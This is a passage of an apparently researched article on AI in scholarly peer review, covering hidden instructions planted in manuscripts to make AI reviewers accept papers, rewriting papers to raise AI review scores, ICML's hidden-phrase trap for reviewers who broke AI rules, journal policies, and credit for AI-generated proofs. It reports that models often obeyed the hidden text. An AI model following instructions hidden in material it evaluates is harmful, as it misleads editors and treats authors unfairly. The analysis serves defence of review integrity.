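| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

The warning helped against the manipulation authors would actually attempt, which is hiding instructions to accept a paper, so Tomazini and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that it made no meaningful difference. Those instructions changed the recommendation in 58 of 77 cases without the warning (75%) and in 31 with it (40%). In the other 643 of the 720 cases, the hidden instruction was to reject the paper, because the models had accepted most papers to begin with. A model that rejected one of these papers because it had discovered the hidden text would count as having obeyed it. But the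 warning still failed against 40% of the instructions to accept, which is far too often for an editor to rely on it.

Searching a file for suspicious words takes little effort, but authors can choose other words. An editor could instead give the model an image of each page, so that its input is roughly what a person sees. These experiments did not test that defence.

### Rewriting for the reviewer

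Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), a Science News article, describes tests by Baumann and colleagues in which a model received a paper and its AI review, then rewrote the paper without adding any experiments. Across 60 conference papers and several reviewing models, the rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points out of ten, for about 25 cents a paper. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as extra words of emphasis or caution, but some added interpretations that the results did not support.

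Rewriting only the abstract can raise review scores more. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The strongest version of the method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original review had recommended rejection. The reviewers also gave higher marks for soundness, although the science was the same.

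Human reviewers are impressionable too. At one computer science conference, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, according to a study that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite. Baumann and colleagues reply that human biases differ and partly cancel out, whereas one rewriting method can work on many AI reviewers. Searching for hidden text cannot stop this, and most journals allow authors to polish their prose with AI. The simplest precaution is to leave scores out of AI reviews, as the AAAI conference did in its 2026 pilot. This reduces the influence of a vague impression of quality, though a persuasive rewrite could still distract the reviewer from an error.

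### Reviews that AI has already written

ICML tried to measure reviewers' secret use of language models directly. For 2026 it offered reviewers two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the second had to work under the first. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers then tried to catch violations by hiding an instruction in each PDF. It told a model to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. In trials before the submission deadline, most leading models followed such instructions more than 80% of the time.

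The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers. The 1% is a minimum, since the trap caught only people who gave a model the file and pasted in its answer. The total also includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI use. Retraction Watch later noted that scientists had objected to a conference's use of such traps.

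Other estimates are much higher but include permitted use. Baumann and colleagues report that a detector labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed AI if reviewers disclosed it, so some of these reviews were within the rules. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR's 2024 reviews had some help from AI, a broader category. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing.

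### The rules so far

Rules about AI differ, but most hold a person responsible. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and to take responsibility for what it produces. A reviewer who posts false claims or invented references can have their own papers rejected. NeurIPS banned AI for the main tasks of reviewing in 2025, then in 2026 began an experiment that randomly assigns willing reviewers to work with or without it. Area chairs will judge the reviews without knowing which reviewers were assigned to use AI.

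Medical journals worry mainly about confidentiality. Tomazini and colleagues cite a survey in which 78 of the 100 leading journals gave guidance on AI in peer review. Of those, 59% banned it and 41% allowed it if the manuscript stayed confidential. *JAMA* and *The Lancet* forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI tools.

In September 2026 South Korea's science ministry issued guidance for publicly funded research. Under it, researchers remain responsible for their results and keep the rights to them even when AI has helped, according to Edaily's *“AI가 쓴 연구라도 책임은 연구자”…국가R&D에 AI 윤리 가이드* (2026). South Korean guidelines also ban hidden prompts.

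### Must a critic be a peer?

In *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that such rules do not go far enough. He sees review as a conversation within a scientific community. A peer knows the disputes a paper belongs to, cares whether its claims are true, and can be questioned and persuaded. A language model has no stake in the answer and cannot be embarrassed by being wrong. If its output decides whether a manuscript is accepted, the editor, the publisher and the company that made the model can each disclaim responsibility.

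One reply, in the spirit of Merton's universalism, is that a criticism should be judged on its content. Authors can seldom question human reviewers directly either, because most are anonymous. Porsdam Mann and colleagues insist that AI review should be compared with peer review as it is. In practice, the editor is usually the one who answers to the author.

An AI reviewer might overlook a footnote explaining the patient numbers in a trial and wrongly report that they are inconsistent. The author can refute the claim by pointing to the footnote, but if the editor has already rejected the paper, or the accusation is public, somebody has to reverse the decision and correct the record. The system may also be making the same mistake about dozens of other papers. Each author can refute it separately, but only whoever runs the system can fix it. An objection that the conclusions are overstated is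 harder to answer, because no footnote can settle it and the author needs somebody to argue with.

Suppose the AI reviewer misses biased randomisation, and doctors adopt a treatment that does not work. The reply about content doesn't help, because there is no criticism to examine. Bhardwaj's argument helps only slightly more, because a human reviewer who missed the same flaw would probably never hear about it. An AI reviewer has the advantage that the editor can run it on similar papers afterwards and measure how often it misses such flaws, provided the editor has kept a record of the model and its instructions and the model is still available. The same test would not work on a human reviewer who has since learned of the flaw. Someone must be responsible for running the test, and the natural choice is the editor who decided to rely on the system.

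Reviewers who sign *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* pledge to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that peer review assumes authors have chosen their claims deliberately and are prepared to defend them. They admit that AI prose is an imperfect sign that an author hasn't met this standard, and they want journals to find better signs.

### Credit for AI mathematics

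These issues are easier to separate in machine-checked proofs, because nobody needs to vouch for the logic. Mathematicians still disagree about whose name should go on an AI-generated proof. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

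Readers can also see from the name on a proof whom to ask about it. Someone must explain whether the formal statement matches the theorem claimed in the paper, acknowledge earlier work and withdraw the paper if it is wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, so a company can do at least part of this. Claude can answer questions about a proof, but Anthropic would have to take responsibility for a retraction. This is a good reason to require a responsible person or organisation on every paper, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit, since whoever answers for a proof need not have found it.

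In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a different objection. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. For example, anyone can use some algebra to verify the map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, but the algebra doesn't explain why such a map exists.

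When a critic finds an example for which a theorem fails, the author can correct the paper by adding a condition that excludes the example. An author who also understands why the theorem failed can tell whether the same mistake affects their other papers. Specialists may understand a result well enough to be right in believing it even when its proof is faulty, as they were with the Unbalanced Group Theorem. But understanding can also make critics careless, as Zeilberger suspects it did his referees.
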